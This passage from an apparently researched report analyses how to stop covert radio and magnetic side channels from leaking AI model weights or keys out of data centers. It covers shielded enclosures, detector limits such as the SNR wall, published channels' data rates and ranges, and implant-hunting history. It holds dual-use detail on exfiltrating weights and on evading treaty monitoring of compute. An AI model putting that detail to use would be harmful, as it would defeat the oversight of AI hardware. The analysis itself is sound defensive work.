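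Containing leakage is much easier if inspectors can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, because the enclosure then doesn't have to be perfect. MIRI argues that this rate is useless for training a model across separate machines that must constantly exchange results, and nearly useless for secretly running a model, especially if inspectors periodically wipe the machines' memory.

Inspectors can make up for a cheaper enclosure by adding radio noise inside it. The owner can't predict the noise, but the inspectors generate it and can subtract it from their sensor's readings. MIRI cites a demonstration on ordinary radios that suppressed such noise by 39 dB. Limiting a 1 GHz channel to about 1 kilobit per second takes a combined 62 dB from shielding and noise. An enclosure that blocked 30 dB would therefore be enough if the added noise were 32 dB stronger than any signal the owner could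 send undetected.

The inspectors would also keep the exact sensitivity of their sensors secret, perhaps announcing only that it is better than 50 dB. An owner who fears that the sensors are 20 dB better than that has to transmit with a hundredth of the power. For a signal already far below the noise, this also cuts the maximum data rate about a hundredfold, even if the sensors are no better than announced. This works only until someone steals the specifications or works them out by testing. Secrecy also makes it harder for the owner to check that the sensors aren't collecting its own secrets, which an agreement would have to protect.

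Unannounced inspections add a similar uncertainty, because the owner doesn't know when inspectors will come or which machines they will pick at random. MIRI suggests teams drawn from several organizations, whose members would watch one another as well as the equipment. Inspectors could look for transmitters and undeclared drives, X-ray parts, or take some machines apart completely. The proposal leaves open whether complete teardowns favor the inspectors or a state that hides hardware expertly, and it offers only an intuition that the risk would deter cheating.

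### What the parts would cost

MIRI estimates that the parts for an eight-rack enclosure would cost $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the $32 million cost of the racks. The steel for the outside would cost only $310 to $445. Power filters probably account for most of the total, perhaps along with the noise-generating and monitoring electronics.

The range is wide because manufacturers mostly build these filters by hand to order, so there is no market price for large quantities. The low figure is the total cost of a filter's main components, doubled to allow for assembly and testing. Both figures assume mass production for data centers worldwide. A single company ordering filters today could pay considerably more.

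The estimate also leaves out the cost of staff and inspections. Taking apart or destroying a sample of ten racks would cost about $40 million in hardware. The same money would buy parts for 270 to 1,100 eight-rack units, so one thorough inspection could cost more than enclosing a very large cluster.

AI training could add to the cost of parts. Optical fibers can carry hidden signals that an ordinary network monitor doesn't look for. The surest remedy is to convert the light to an electrical signal and back at the edge of the enclosure. A handful of converters per unit might be enough for machines that answer users' requests, but training needs hundreds. MIRI estimates that these would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. Even 1 percent would be $320,000, more than twice the top of the estimate. The cheaper alternative is a passive sensor that switches between fibers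 and whose capability is kept secret, which again relies on deterrence.

The author reached these conclusions in three weeks of research and recommends building a prototype and having a hostile team attack it. The figures are good evidence that the raw materials aren't the obstacle, but much weaker evidence about whether the complete system would work.

### A thief who can afford to be caught

A spy stealing from an AI company differs from a government that has signed an agreement mainly in that the spy may keep what has already left the building. Inspectors who catch a cheat at a data center can stop the forbidden computation. But if a company finds a transmitter after it has sent an encryption key, the thief still has the key, though the company can replace the key before anyone uses it.

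When the thief keeps the gain even when caught, the expected value of stealing becomes g − pS, so deterrence requires S > g/p. The table compares the two cases.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection cancels the gain | Penalty needed if the thief keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain | 100 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | equal to the gain | 2 times |
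| 90% | 0.11 times | 1.1 times |
| 99% | 0.01 times | 1.01 times |

A very good detector can deter a thief even with a small penalty, provided that detection cancels the gain. If the thief keeps the gain, no detector deters anyone whose penalty is smaller than the gain. More sensors would still help the company interrupt a long transmission, but they wouldn't discourage the attempt.

The penalty for a state that steals a model may well be small. American inspectors found the Great Seal bug in 1952 and Soviet implants in embassy typewriters in 1984, so exposure evidently didn't deter the Soviet Union. A company may also struggle to show who was responsible. Under an inspection agreement, the owner has to answer for any hidden transmitter in its data center, but an implant in a company's server could have come from several governments, a competitor or an employee. If the company has a one in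 five chance of identifying the culprit, the expected penalty is a fifth of the nominal penalty.

Individuals are easier to deter than governments. An engineer who plants a device for a foreign service risks prison, and the service can't easily compensate for that. The prospect of an unannounced search might therefore dissuade the person a state needs inside the building, even if it doesn't worry the state. Malware that arrives over a network or in a delivered part may not need an insider. More generally, *SoK* points out that defenders don't always know what motivates an attacker, and that some attackers don't weigh losses against gains at all.

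A company guarding keys would also have to tolerate less leakage, so it would need more of the shielding and filtering that MIRI's design leaves out to save money.

In other respects a company is better placed than treaty inspectors. It owns the building, so it can open any server, watch any door and change the wiring without negotiating. It can also keep phones and visitors out of the hall, which removes many of the places where a thief could put a receiver. MIRI's enclosures and filters would work just as well for a company, because they weaken signals whether or not the thief fears being caught. The hidden sensitivity and surprise inspections lose much of their value as deterrents, though they may still find something.

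### Doors, seams and receivers inside the shield

Supporters of monitoring reply that a shield protects only while it is intact and closed. Technicians have to open it to replace parts, and MIRI's own design includes maintenance doors. If a door on a 100 dB rack stood open for one minute a day, and the shielding did nothing during that minute, a steady signal would leak about 7 million times as much energy in that minute as in the rest of the day. At 1 megabit per second, a minute is enough to send 50,000 lines of code more than three times over.

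Seams and gaskets wear out less visibly. If a worn gasket reduced the shielding from 100 dB to 60 dB, ten thousand times as much power would get through but the rack would look the same, so somebody has to measure the shielding. MIRI suggests that inspectors switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure what leaks out. A permanent receiver outside could monitor for leaks between those tests, as Bastille advertises. It would detect a failing seal only if something inside was transmitting strongly enough, so a company might leave a weak test transmitter in the rack. That would need an exception to the *SL5 Standard*'s ban on wireless devices.

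Operators also need to check that the ban on wireless equipment is being followed, because someone may forget to remove a radio or hide one on purpose. A search at the door may find a phone, but a radio receiver has a better chance of finding a transmitter inside a delivered server once the transmitter starts sending.

Shielding also makes detection easier. A shielded room keeps out most signals from phone masts and neighboring offices, so the baseline contains far fewer of them. The shield also gives the defender an advantage over the thief, because a receiver inside a 100 dB enclosure gets about ten billion times as much power from a transmitter in the room as a receiver just outside. MIRI therefore places its sensors inside the enclosure, where a signal strong enough to escape should be easier to detect.

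The metal walls don't shield the receiver from the servers' radio noise, because both are inside the room. The walls also reflect signals, which can make the location estimate less accurate. A system in a shielded hall might therefore be more likely to notice a transmitter but less able to locate it. Putting a receiver in each enclosure would largely solve the location problem, since an alert would at least identify the right group of racks, but it would take many more receivers.

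Existing data halls are a more immediate problem. The *SL5 Standard* warns that companies can't add its long-term measures at short notice, and nobody has yet tested MIRI's retrofit as a complete system. Radio receivers are quicker to install; US Central Command allowed 192 hours for its sensors. A company that considers containment more important may still have to start with monitoring in the halls it already runs.

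## Can a receiver pick a covert signal out of a data hall's noise?

A company that starts with radio monitoring in an existing hall needs to know whether a receiver can detect one server's covert signal while thousands of others are running. Researchers who build covert channels disagree about this. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) lists high false-alarm rates as the drawback of outside radio monitoring, as does his paper on SATAn. Bari and Sen's *NoiseHopper* says that any spectrum monitoring tool can detect the earlier radio channels. Bari and Sen had a reason to stress this, because their own design is one of several newer ones that imitate background noise and are harder to detect. Neither claim is based on a test in a data hall.

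### Detecting a signal by its power

The simplest method, energy detection, measures how much power arrives and raises an alert if there is too much. UC Davis describes the version radio astronomers use. A filter passes only the frequencies of interest, a detector squares the voltage to obtain the power, and an averaging stage smooths fluctuations before a meter records the result. A monitoring system does the same in software, then compares the result with the baseline.

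Averaging matters because noise fluctuates. If a receiver averages N independent samples, the result typically varies by about 1/√N of the noise power. A signal raises the average by a fraction equal to the SNR. To detect a weak signal, the receiver therefore needs about

N = (a + b)² / SNR²

samples. The number a sets how rarely noise alone triggers an alert, and b sets how reliably a real signal does. For a false-alarm chance of one in a million, a is 4.75. For a 90 percent chance of detection, b is 1.28. At an SNR of −20 dB, which is 0.01, the receiver needs about 364,000 samples. A slice of spectrum 1 MHz wide yields about a million independent samples per second, so this takes 0.4 seconds. One in a million may sound too strict, but a receiver that makes a decision every 0.4 seconds makes more than 200,000 a day.

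The required listening time is inversely proportional to the square of the SNR, so every 10 dB drop multiplies it by 100. A signal at an SNR of −30 dB takes 36 seconds to detect, and one at −40 dB takes an hour. The transmitter has to stay on for all of that time. A 10-millisecond burst yields only 10,000 samples, so the receiver can't detect it reliably below about −12 dB.

The SNR also depends on how finely the receiver divides the spectrum. Guri (2020), in *AIR-FI*, recorded a covert signal near 2.4 GHz that was only about 1 kHz wide. A receiver that measures a 1 MHz slice takes in a thousand times as much noise as one that measures only that 1 kHz, so its SNR is 30 dB lower. The Berkeley Nucleonics receiver, with steps of about 30.5 kHz, would lose 15 dB. A signal at −20 dB in the 1 MHz slice would be at +10 dB in a 1 kHz slice, where a receiver could detect it within a few milliseconds.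 But the receiver would then have to check a thousand slices instead of one, and noise could cause a false alarm in any of them.

### The SNR wall

The calculation above assumes that the receiver knows the average noise power exactly. In 2008 Tandra and Sahai showed how much depends on this. Suppose the noise could be anywhere from 1 dB below its expected level to 1 dB above it. One decibel is a factor of 1.26, which they call ρ. The quietest possible noise plus a signal then gives the same total power as the loudest possible noise alone when

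SNR = ρ − 1/ρ

If the noise power is uncertain by 1 dB either way, an energy detector can't reliably find a signal weaker than about 0.46 (1.26 − 0.79) times the nominal noise power, or −3.3 dB. Listening longer doesn't lower this limit, called the SNR wall, because more samples only give a more precise measurement of a total that could still be noise alone.

| Noise level uncertain by | Weakest signal an energy detector can reliably find |
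|---|---|
| 0.01 dB | −23.4 dB |
| 0.1 dB | −13.4 dB |
| 0.5 dB | −6.4 dB |
| 1 dB | −3.3 dB |
| 3 dB | +1.7 dB |

To detect the −20 dB signal in the earlier example, the receiver would need an estimate of the noise power that is accurate to within about half a percent.

Other researchers have found the same effect while studying radios that look for unused frequencies. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) reports that increasing the number of samples from 40,000 to 180,000 at −20 dB improved the detection rate when the noise level was known, but barely changed it when the level was uncertain. In an example from *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010), the noise level was uncertain by only 0.33 dB. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the energy detector had a 28 percent chance of finding the signal, compared with more than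 99.9 percent without that uncertainty.

The radio noise in a data hall changes with what the servers are doing. Guri distinguishes two kinds of emission from a computer's memory. One continues for as long as the machine is on, and the other rises and falls as programs read and write data. If a receiver picks up a hundred equally noisy servers and 26 more start work, the noise rises by 1 dB. The synchronized steps of AI training could change the level within a second. A baseline recorded on a quiet weekend would therefore be a poor guide to the noise on a busy weekday.

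Load also changes the path that radio waves take. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that detects tampering by sending radio signals through a server's enclosure. The researchers took a reference measurement with the server off, then started it and ran the processor hard between two idle periods. The measurements changed sharply when the power supply and main fans came on. The researchers attribute such changes to moving fans, vibration and the expansion of warm parts. The system measured its own test signal, not the server's noise, but a covert signal leaving the enclosure would pass the same fans.

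The defender can partly get around the wall by measuring the noise at nearby frequencies at the same moment. An equal rise across a whole megahertz is probably caused by load, while a rise in a single 1 kHz slice comes from a narrower source. This works well for a signal as narrow as AIR-FI's and less well for one that is hundreds of kilohertz wide. It also requires the hall's noise to vary smoothly with frequency, but memory clocks produce narrow peaks. In the AIR-FI tests, two workstations with the same model of motherboard transmitted only about 500 Hz apart. In a hall of identical servers, many legitimate peaks could lie close to the frequency of a covert one.

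### Who is closer to the server

The defender's best advantage over a thief outside the building is distance. In open air, a sensor 5 meters from a server receives

20 log₁₀(100/5) = 26 dB

more signal than an identical receiver 100 meters away. That is 400 times the power. If both receivers have the same noise and the signal is weak, an energy detector at 5 meters needs 160,000 times fewer samples. A wall that blocks 15 dB would increase the advantage to 41 dB.

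A thief can recover some of this. A large directional antenna might add 20 dB. The thief also knows the signal's form, because the malware and the receiver share a code. At −20 dB, a receiver programmed with the exact waveform needs only about 1,800 samples, while an energy detector needs 364,000 to meet the same standard. The defender can't use the waveform this way without first finding the malware.

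The sensor is also surrounded by noisy servers, while the thief's receiver may be somewhere quiet. American emission rules give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Above 960 MHz, they allow commercial equipment to produce a field of 300 microvolts per meter 10 meters away. At 2.4 GHz, a server right at that limit would give a simple antenna 5 meters away about 25 dB more power than the thermal noise in a 1 MHz band. That would erase nearly all of the defender's 26 dB advantage. Servers emit far less than the limit at most frequencies, but a sensor in a hall picks up many servers at once. The building's walls may preserve the defender's lead, since they weaken the covert signal without reducing the noise in the thief's receiver.

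If the thief's receiver is inside the hall, the advantage can shift to the thief. A phone 1 meter from the server receives a signal 14 dB stronger than a ceiling sensor 5 meters away does. Guri measured about the same difference for RAMBO, in which malware makes a computer's memory emit radio signals. The SNR was 30 dB at 1 meter and 15 dB at 5 meters. Suppose the noise in a data hall were 25 dB stronger than in his tests. The phone's SNR would be 5 dB, at which one of the AIR-FI tests still had no errors. The ceiling sensor's would be −10 dB, below the SNR wall for a noise uncertainty of 1 dB, so the thief could read the message while the energy detector missed it.

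In that example, the defender could detect the signal by knowing the noise level to within 0.1 dB, which would lower the SNR wall to −13.4 dB. Moving the sensor from 5 meters away to 1 meter would give it the same SNR as the phone, but covering every rack that closely would take many more sensors. Searching people at the door might keep the phone out.

Distance matters much more for magnetic signals, because the field fades with the cube of the distance. A magnetic sensor 5 meters away would receive 42 dB less than a thief's sensor at 1 meter, so it would be almost useless against a channel that works only beside the server.

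### Detectors that use more than power

A covert signal differs from noise in rhythm as well as strength. Its fixed-length symbols create a regular pattern in a radio recording, as they do in a fan's log. Engineers call such signals cyclostationary, and *Cyclostationary Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radios Using FRESH Filters* (2013) applies the idea to finding weak transmissions. Thermal noise has no rhythm at any strength, so misjudging its level affects a detector that looks for rhythm much less than one that measures energy.

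AIR-FI also opens every packet with the same pattern, as Fansmitter does with its blocks. A detector could look for this pattern, which takes up 8 of each packet's 48 bits. But servers in a data hall produce many repeating patterns of their own, from memory refreshes to the steps of a training job, so the detector has to learn which ones are normal.

A computer can also compare the outputs of several receivers. The noise from one receiver's circuits is unrelated to the noise from another's, so if the computer multiplies two outputs together and averages the products, the circuit noise shrinks toward zero and any signal that reached both receivers remains. This method doesn't require an estimate of the noise level. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* tested a detector that works on this principle. It performed slightly worse than an energy detector given the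 exact noise level, but much better than one whose noise estimate was uncertain by 0.5 to 2 dB. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB, it kept improving as the number of samples rose.

But noise from the servers also reaches both receivers, and multiplying their outputs doesn't remove it. In *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved that a leading detector of this kind also has an SNR wall. The wall appears when the noise is "colored", meaning stronger at some frequencies than others, and the degree of coloring is uncertain. Noise from memory clocks and power supplies is colored. Pooling power readings doesn't remove the wall either. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) derives one for groups of energy detectors, both when they share their measurements and when each reports a yes-or-no decision.

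Receivers in different places are still useful, because reflections make signal strength erratic. The signal from one AIR-FI workstation had an SNR of 5 dB at 90 centimeters, 20 dB at 1.8 meters and 3 dB at 2.1 meters. A single sensor in a weak spot could miss a signal that another sensor, farther away, would detect easily.

A data center operator has a record of what the servers are doing, information that radio engineers usually lack. If this record let the operator predict the hall's noise to within 0.1 dB instead of 1 dB, the weakest signal the receiver could detect, however long it ran, would fall by 10 dB. That is equivalent to moving the receiver to about a third of its distance from the transmitter. The predictions would have to follow changes in load closely. Nobody has shown that server records can predict radio noise that well, but the idea is easy to test.

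The comparison could also help find the source. An operator might record the strength of a suspicious signal once a second for an hour and compare it with each server's memory activity. With 3,600 readings, an unrelated server would typically show a correlation of about 0.02. The best chance match among 5,000 unrelated servers would be around 0.06, so a correlation of 0.2 would be worth investigating. Malware could falsify the activity record, but radio bursts near a server recorded as idle would look suspicious. Servers that run the same job would be hard to tell apart, because their activity rises and falls together.

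The operator can also suspend a suspect server for a few seconds at randomly chosen times and check whether the signal weakens. If the signal were unrelated to the server and equally likely to be weaker or stronger during each pause, it would be weaker in all of 20 pauses only about once in a million tries. The test uses some computing time, so it makes sense only after another method has raised suspicion.

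### What the channels need, and what their authors say about detection

AIR-FI uses a computer's ordinary memory to produce signals in the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band. A software-defined radio, which does most of its processing in software, received 100 bits per second. The range was about 2 meters for two workstations and 8 meters for another. Ordinary Wi-Fi adapters received between 1 and 16 bits per second. Guri expects legitimate Wi-Fi traffic to cause many false alarms in a monitor, but this is much less of a problem in a hall that bans Wi-Fi.

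He also ran heavy calculations on the transmitting computer. The SNR fell to 4.8 dB with six processor cores busy and to 3.1 dB with eight. A server's own work can therefore drown out a covert signal, making the message harder for the thief to read and for the defender to find.

RAMBO uses emissions at the memory's clock frequency and its multiples, so memory with a 1.6 GHz clock also emits around 3.2 and 4.8 GHz. At 100 bits per second, the receiver made no errors at 7 meters. At 1,000 bits per second, the range was 3 meters, with errors in 2 to 4 percent of the bits. At 5,000 or more, the error rate was mostly above 5 percent. In Guri's setup, a defender's receiver at 5 meters would have had a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB. That is strong enough to stand out on a screen, so his warning about false alarms must concern telling the signal apart from legitimate emissions. He reports many false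 alarms when monitoring memory operations on the computer itself, but gives no false-alarm measurements for radio monitoring.

BitJabber is far faster: according to MIRI, Zhan and colleagues showed in 2020 that it could send 300,000 bits per second at point-blank range and 100,000 through a concrete wall 15 centimeters thick. It used memory clocks at 667 and 800 MHz. MIRI gives BitJabber's range as about 3 meters with a metal desktop case and more than 8 meters with a glass one, while Bari and Sen give a maximum of 2 meters.

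A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 80 billion bits would take about three days to send at 300,000 bits per second, or nine days at 100,000. BitJabber is therefore an exception to the view that a model's weights are too large to leave through a side channel, if the thief can keep a receiver within a few meters for days. A transmission this long and fast is also the easiest to detect. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives a minimum SNR of −6.4 dB at the thief's receiver for sending 300,000 bits per second through a 1 MHz channel. A sensor at the same distance could detect such a signal in about a millisecond if its estimate of the noise level were accurate to within 0.5 dB. An encryption key is harder to protect, because BitJabber could send one in under a millisecond.

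In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied the load on a processor to create a magnetic field below 50 Hz, which can pass through a metal enclosure. The figures that MIRI cites, 40 bits per second and 1.5 meters, come from different tests. At 40 bits per second, the sensor had to be within a few centimeters, and by 20 centimeters, 20 to 30 percent of the bits were wrong. At 1 meter the practical rate was 1 bit per second, although a short test message from the server got through at 5 bits per second from 1.5 meters. At these slower rates, an encryption key would take between about 50 seconds and four minutes to leave a shielded rack, rather than the six seconds it would take at 40 bits per second.

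Running other tasks on the same computer hardly affected ODINI. At 20 centimeters the SNR was 36.5 dB when the computer was otherwise idle, 34 dB during heavy calculations and 32 dB during a backup. Guri and colleagues suggest that a defender could monitor the magnetic field near the computer, but warn of false alarms.

The newest of these channels is the most relevant to AI, because it uses a graphics processor (GPU). Xiao, Feng and Han's *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* presents MagWhisper, a 2026 design in which malware varies the magnetic field around the GPU's power cable at roughly 400 to 1,500 Hz. It sent 133 bits per second to a sensor 10 centimeters from the computer. At 72 bits per second, it reached 35 centimeters with 5.5 percent of the bits wrong. The sensor cost about $3.

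The same malware also changed the radio emissions from the GPU's memory near 5.5 GHz. A directional antenna received 133 bits per second at distances up to 14 meters, with fewer than 0.7 percent of the bits wrong. That range greatly weakens the assumption that a thief must be beside the server, at least if the server has no radio shielding. A signal that travels this far is also easier to detect. In open air, a sensor 5 meters away would receive about 9 dB more than one at 14 meters with the same antenna. A monitoring system has to cover 5.5 GHz to pick up the signal, and many do because Wi-Fi uses nearby frequencies. Xiao and colleagues don't report testing whether a monitoring system would detect it.

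| Channel | Band | Rate and range | Reported detectability from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-FI | 2.4 GHz | 100 bit/s at 2 to 8 m; 1 to 16 bit/s with a Wi-Fi adapter | Guri expects many false alarms from ordinary Wi-Fi; Bari and Sen consider it visible |
| RAMBO | Memory clock and its multiples, in the GHz range | 100 bit/s at 7 m; 1,000 bit/s at 3 m | Guri expects high rates of false alarms; no test |
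| BitJabber | 667 and 800 MHz | 300,000 bit/s at point-blank range; maximum range 2 m or more than 8 m, depending on the source and the case | Bari and Sen consider it visible; no test cited |
| ODINI | Magnetic, below 50 Hz | 1 bit/s at 1 m; 40 bit/s within a few centimeters | Guri and colleagues expect false alarms; no test |
| MagWhisper, magnetic | About 0.4 to 1.5 kHz | 133 bit/s at 10 cm; 72 bit/s at 35 cm | Not reported |
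| MagWhisper, radio | 5.5 GHz | 133 bit/s at 14 m | Not reported |

None of these results comes from a test beside many running servers. Guri tested AIR-FI on four workstations and RAMBO on three. ODINI ran on six kinds of computer, one of them a server, and MagWhisper on one desktop with three models of consumer GPU. MIRI's account of BitJabber mentions only desktop cases. AI accelerators use a different type of memory from the consumer GPUs in the MagWhisper tests, so their radio emissions could be at other frequencies and much weaker or stronger.

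### How noisy is a data hall?

Public measurements of radio noise in data halls are scarce and were made for other purposes. Hogsett (2001) studied electromagnetic interference and static discharges in large server installations and found that they significantly threatened the equipment's reliability. Interference strong enough to disrupt a server is far above the level that would hide a covert signal. The study also predates GPU clusters and today's memory, so its numbers would be of little use for the bands in the table.

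Engineers who worry about a data center disturbing its neighbors have tried to predict its emissions. *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks* explains that a full simulation of so many racks is too large to run. The method is to measure one rack's emissions, replace the rack with a simple equivalent source, and add up many such sources. This could produce a first estimate of a hall's noise with little computation. It wouldn't show how much the noise drifts as the load changes, which determines the SNR wall.

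Radio astronomers have dealt with noise from their computers by containing it. CHIME, a radio telescope in Canada, processes its data on 256 GPU servers. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) describes how the telescope's builders put the servers in shielded cages inside two shipping containers. Power enters through filters, and the optical fibers pass through metal tubes an inch wide and a foot long, which weaken radio waves below about 6 GHz by 190 to 380 dB. The builders evidently expected troublesome noise, but a radio telescope looks for far weaker signals than a security receiver does, so we can't tell from their precautions how much noise a sensor on the ceiling would pick up from the servers.

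The gap extends beyond data centers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says existing information on radio noise from human-made sources is limited and out of date. Companies may have measured their own halls privately. Manufacturers test whether an individual server's strongest emissions are within limits, but those tests don't record how the combined noise of a full hall varies from second to second.

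### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment should start by measuring that variation in a working hall. The ITU (2012), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has published a procedure for making radio noise measurements that others can reproduce. The ITU (2016) also has a method for indoor spaces, where single identifiable sources tend to dominate. Engineers could follow these procedures at several places in the hall, first with the servers idle, then while they train a model, and then while they answer users' requests. They would add magnetic sensors for the lowest frequencies. They would also log each server's activity during the measurements and test how accurately the logs predict the noise. If the predictions are off by 1 dB, energy detectors can't reliably find a signal more than 3.3 dB below the noise, however long they listen, but if the error is only 0.1 dB,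 most of the problem goes away.

The next step is to add signals in a blind test, the same kind a buyer could use to check a vendor's system. An outside team would hide transmitters that match the published covert channels in frequency band, bandwidth and data rate, and would vary their power. The team could also run a harmless version of RAMBO or MagWhisper on a few servers that hold no sensitive data, because a test transmitter may not reproduce how a real server's emissions change with its workload.

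Each signal would reach three groups of receivers: the defender's monitoring sensors about 5 meters from the racks, a thief's receiver one meter from the transmitting server, and another thief's receiver 100 meters away with a directional antenna. The thieves would know the code, but the monitoring staff would not. The staff would use an energy detector, a detector of regular rhythms, and a comparison between sensors, each with and without the server logs. They would have to choose their thresholds before seeing the results.

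With about 300 test transmissions at each power level, the staff could measure a detection rate near 90 percent to within 3 or 4 percentage points. Checking the false-alarm rate takes longer. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than one in a million, they need about three million decisions with no test signal present and no false alarms. At 0.4 seconds per decision, this would take one receiver two weeks for a single 1 MHz slice, though several receivers could share the work if their errors are independent.

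The number to report for each channel is the difference between the lowest power that a thief's receiver can read and the lowest power that the monitors can detect. If the monitors can detect signals too weak for the thief to read even from a meter away, Bari and Sen's claim holds in a data hall as well as in a laboratory. If they detect every signal that the distant receiver can read but miss some that a closer one can, radio monitoring will work as long as guards keep other receivers out of the hall. If the distant receiver can read messages that the monitors miss, the company needs shielding, however much it spends on sensors.

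## Can inspectors find an implant among thousands of servers?

An implant that never transmits won't appear in any radio measurement, even in a hall with little background radio noise. Inspectors have to find the hardware, and a large data center may have 50,000 servers. They have good ways to examine one machine closely, but much more trouble deciding which machines to examine and obtaining one they can trust for comparison.

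### Where an NLJD still works

A nonlinear junction detector (NLJD) responds to every rack, with or without an implant, because it can't distinguish the manufacturer's chips from one that somebody added. The server's metal case also blocks much of the signal, so a weak response doesn't rule out an implant.

Soviet builders deliberately created this problem in the new US embassy building in Moscow. Crypto Museum's *TSCM* reports that they mixed diodes into the concrete, which made real bugs virtually impossible to pick out. They also added wrenches, pipes and other junk to interfere with metal detectors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). The United States stopped construction in August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete.

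In 1991 the head of the KGB handed the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system. The ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB chief had left out a quarter of the bugs. The United States eventually demolished the upper part of the building and rebuilt it with a largely American workforce and materials that armed guards escorted from Finland. It used the lower floors for non-sensitive work. Congress approved $240 million for the project.

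An NLJD is still useful in the parts of a data hall that contain few electronics, such as the space above the ceiling, the void under a raised floor, the cable trays and the insulation around pipes. Its short range helps here because the returned signal falls with the sixth power of distance. A chip 20 centimeters from the antenna returns a million times as much power as an identical chip 2 meters away. By that rule, 10,000 chips in a rack 2 meters away would together return only about 1 percent as much power as one chip at 20 centimeters. An operator could therefore search a ceiling while the servers below are running, although reflections from metal surfaces would make the real margin smaller.

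The detector also responds to legitimate electronics, so the operator would need a list of the smoke detectors, leak sensors, cameras and lights that belong there. Corroded brackets would cause some false readings. The detector can check the outside of a metal pipe but not the inside. It also can't find a hidden optical fiber, which contains no semiconductors. MIRI warns that a fiber less than a millimeter thick could fit inside almost any solid object and carry data or pick up vibrations. Even a bug containing semiconductors may go undetected. From 1968 the CIA fitted some of its bugs with a component that absorbed the detector's signal, according to Crypto Museum.

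### Project GUNMAN

Project GUNMAN is the best-documented search for implants in a building full of equipment. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the project. In August 1983 the NSA learned that another country had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that all but the best-trained technicians would probably miss such a device, even if they took the equipment apart. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines in the United States.

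The Soviet implants were in IBM Selectric typewriters, which print with a rotating ball. Sensors in the implant detected the movement of the metal arms that positioned the ball, which revealed which character the typist had pressed. The implant stored up to eight characters at a time, then sent them by radio in a short burst. It fitted inside a metal bar that looked solid. The first bugged typewriter had reached Moscow in 1976, so the implants had escaped American sweeps for about eight years.

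Maneki blames both outdated equipment and mistakes for the sweep teams' failure to find the implants. Many of the teams' instruments dated from the 1950s, and the implants' radio bursts were too short for the older spectrum analyzers to register. The Soviets could switch the implants off when a team was nearby. They had also set the signals at frequencies close to those of television stations and fitted a filter against the harmonics that a nonlinear junction detector picks up. A newer analyzer might have caught a burst, but only if someone was typing, the implant was on and the analyzer was tuned to the right frequencies.

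In 1978, a technician X-rayed embassy typewriters and nearly found the implants in them. He assumed any implant would draw on the typewriter's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, switch and starting capacitor. He missed the implants because those of that period ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year, but intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for.

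Project GUNMAN succeeded by moving the search to a laboratory. NSA staff sent about 10 tons of new equipment to Moscow and brought about 11 tons back. A team of about 25 inspected each returned item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-ray with one of a known standard. On July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and decided to X-ray the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether he had found a bug, because some models had memory that could explain the extra circuits. They were persuaded when they saw how many circuits were inside a metal bar in the typewriter.

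Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. Once inspectors knew what to look for, they found seven more in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The technician who made the discovery said he was lucky, because after so many hours of looking at X-rays he could easily have missed it.

A data center could copy the method by replacing a few servers with trusted ones and taking the originals away. Inspectors would then have time to open every server they removed without keeping part of the hall out of service. But the NSA could remove nearly all of an embassy's electronics, and nobody can do that with 50,000 working servers. The NSA's odds were also favorable because six of the 44 typewriters were bugged. Inspectors who chose 17 at random and examined them properly would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bugged typewriter.

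### The leaked NSA catalogue

American intelligence built its own implants. An NSA catalogue of surveillance devices leaked in 2013, and LevelBlue's *Detecting A Surveillance State* describes four of the radio devices in the catalogue. HOWLERMONKEY was a short- to medium-range transceiver. RAGEMASTER, hidden in a monitor cable, transmitted the video signal. SURLYSPAWN transmitted keystrokes, and LOUDAUTO transmitted room audio. Another device, COTTONMOUTH, put a radio inside USB equipment to communicate with malware on an isolated computer. These devices are all more than a decade old, and modern versions could be smaller.

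LevelBlue, a security company, suggests looking inside equipment for fine wires connecting an added part, because manufacturers normally connect parts through printed tracks on the circuit board. It also suggests recording the radio background with a suspect device switched off, then on. The company calls this a thought project and notes that the implants may have transmitted only while someone was collecting data. Radio noise from other servers in a data hall would spoil the comparison, so inspectors would do better to move the suspect server to a shielded room. They would have to cut a cable open to see inside it, which would probably ruin it. An X-ray would avoid the damage, and a new cable costs little compared with a server.

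Spies have also altered equipment on its way to the buyer. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) mentions a widely reported case in which intelligence agencies intercepted network equipment, added monitoring hardware and resealed the packages. It also mentions allegations of spy chips on widely used server motherboards, but notes that they are formally contested. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) presents the motherboard story as fact. GUNMAN is well documented, so the case for inspecting servers doesn't depend on that story.

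### Comparing a server with a known-good one

Inspectors can recognize an implant in a server only if they know what the server should contain. MIRI points out that comparing the inside of a component with a known-good reference is already standard practice for detecting counterfeit electronics. The *SL5 Standard* also calls for X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical tests.

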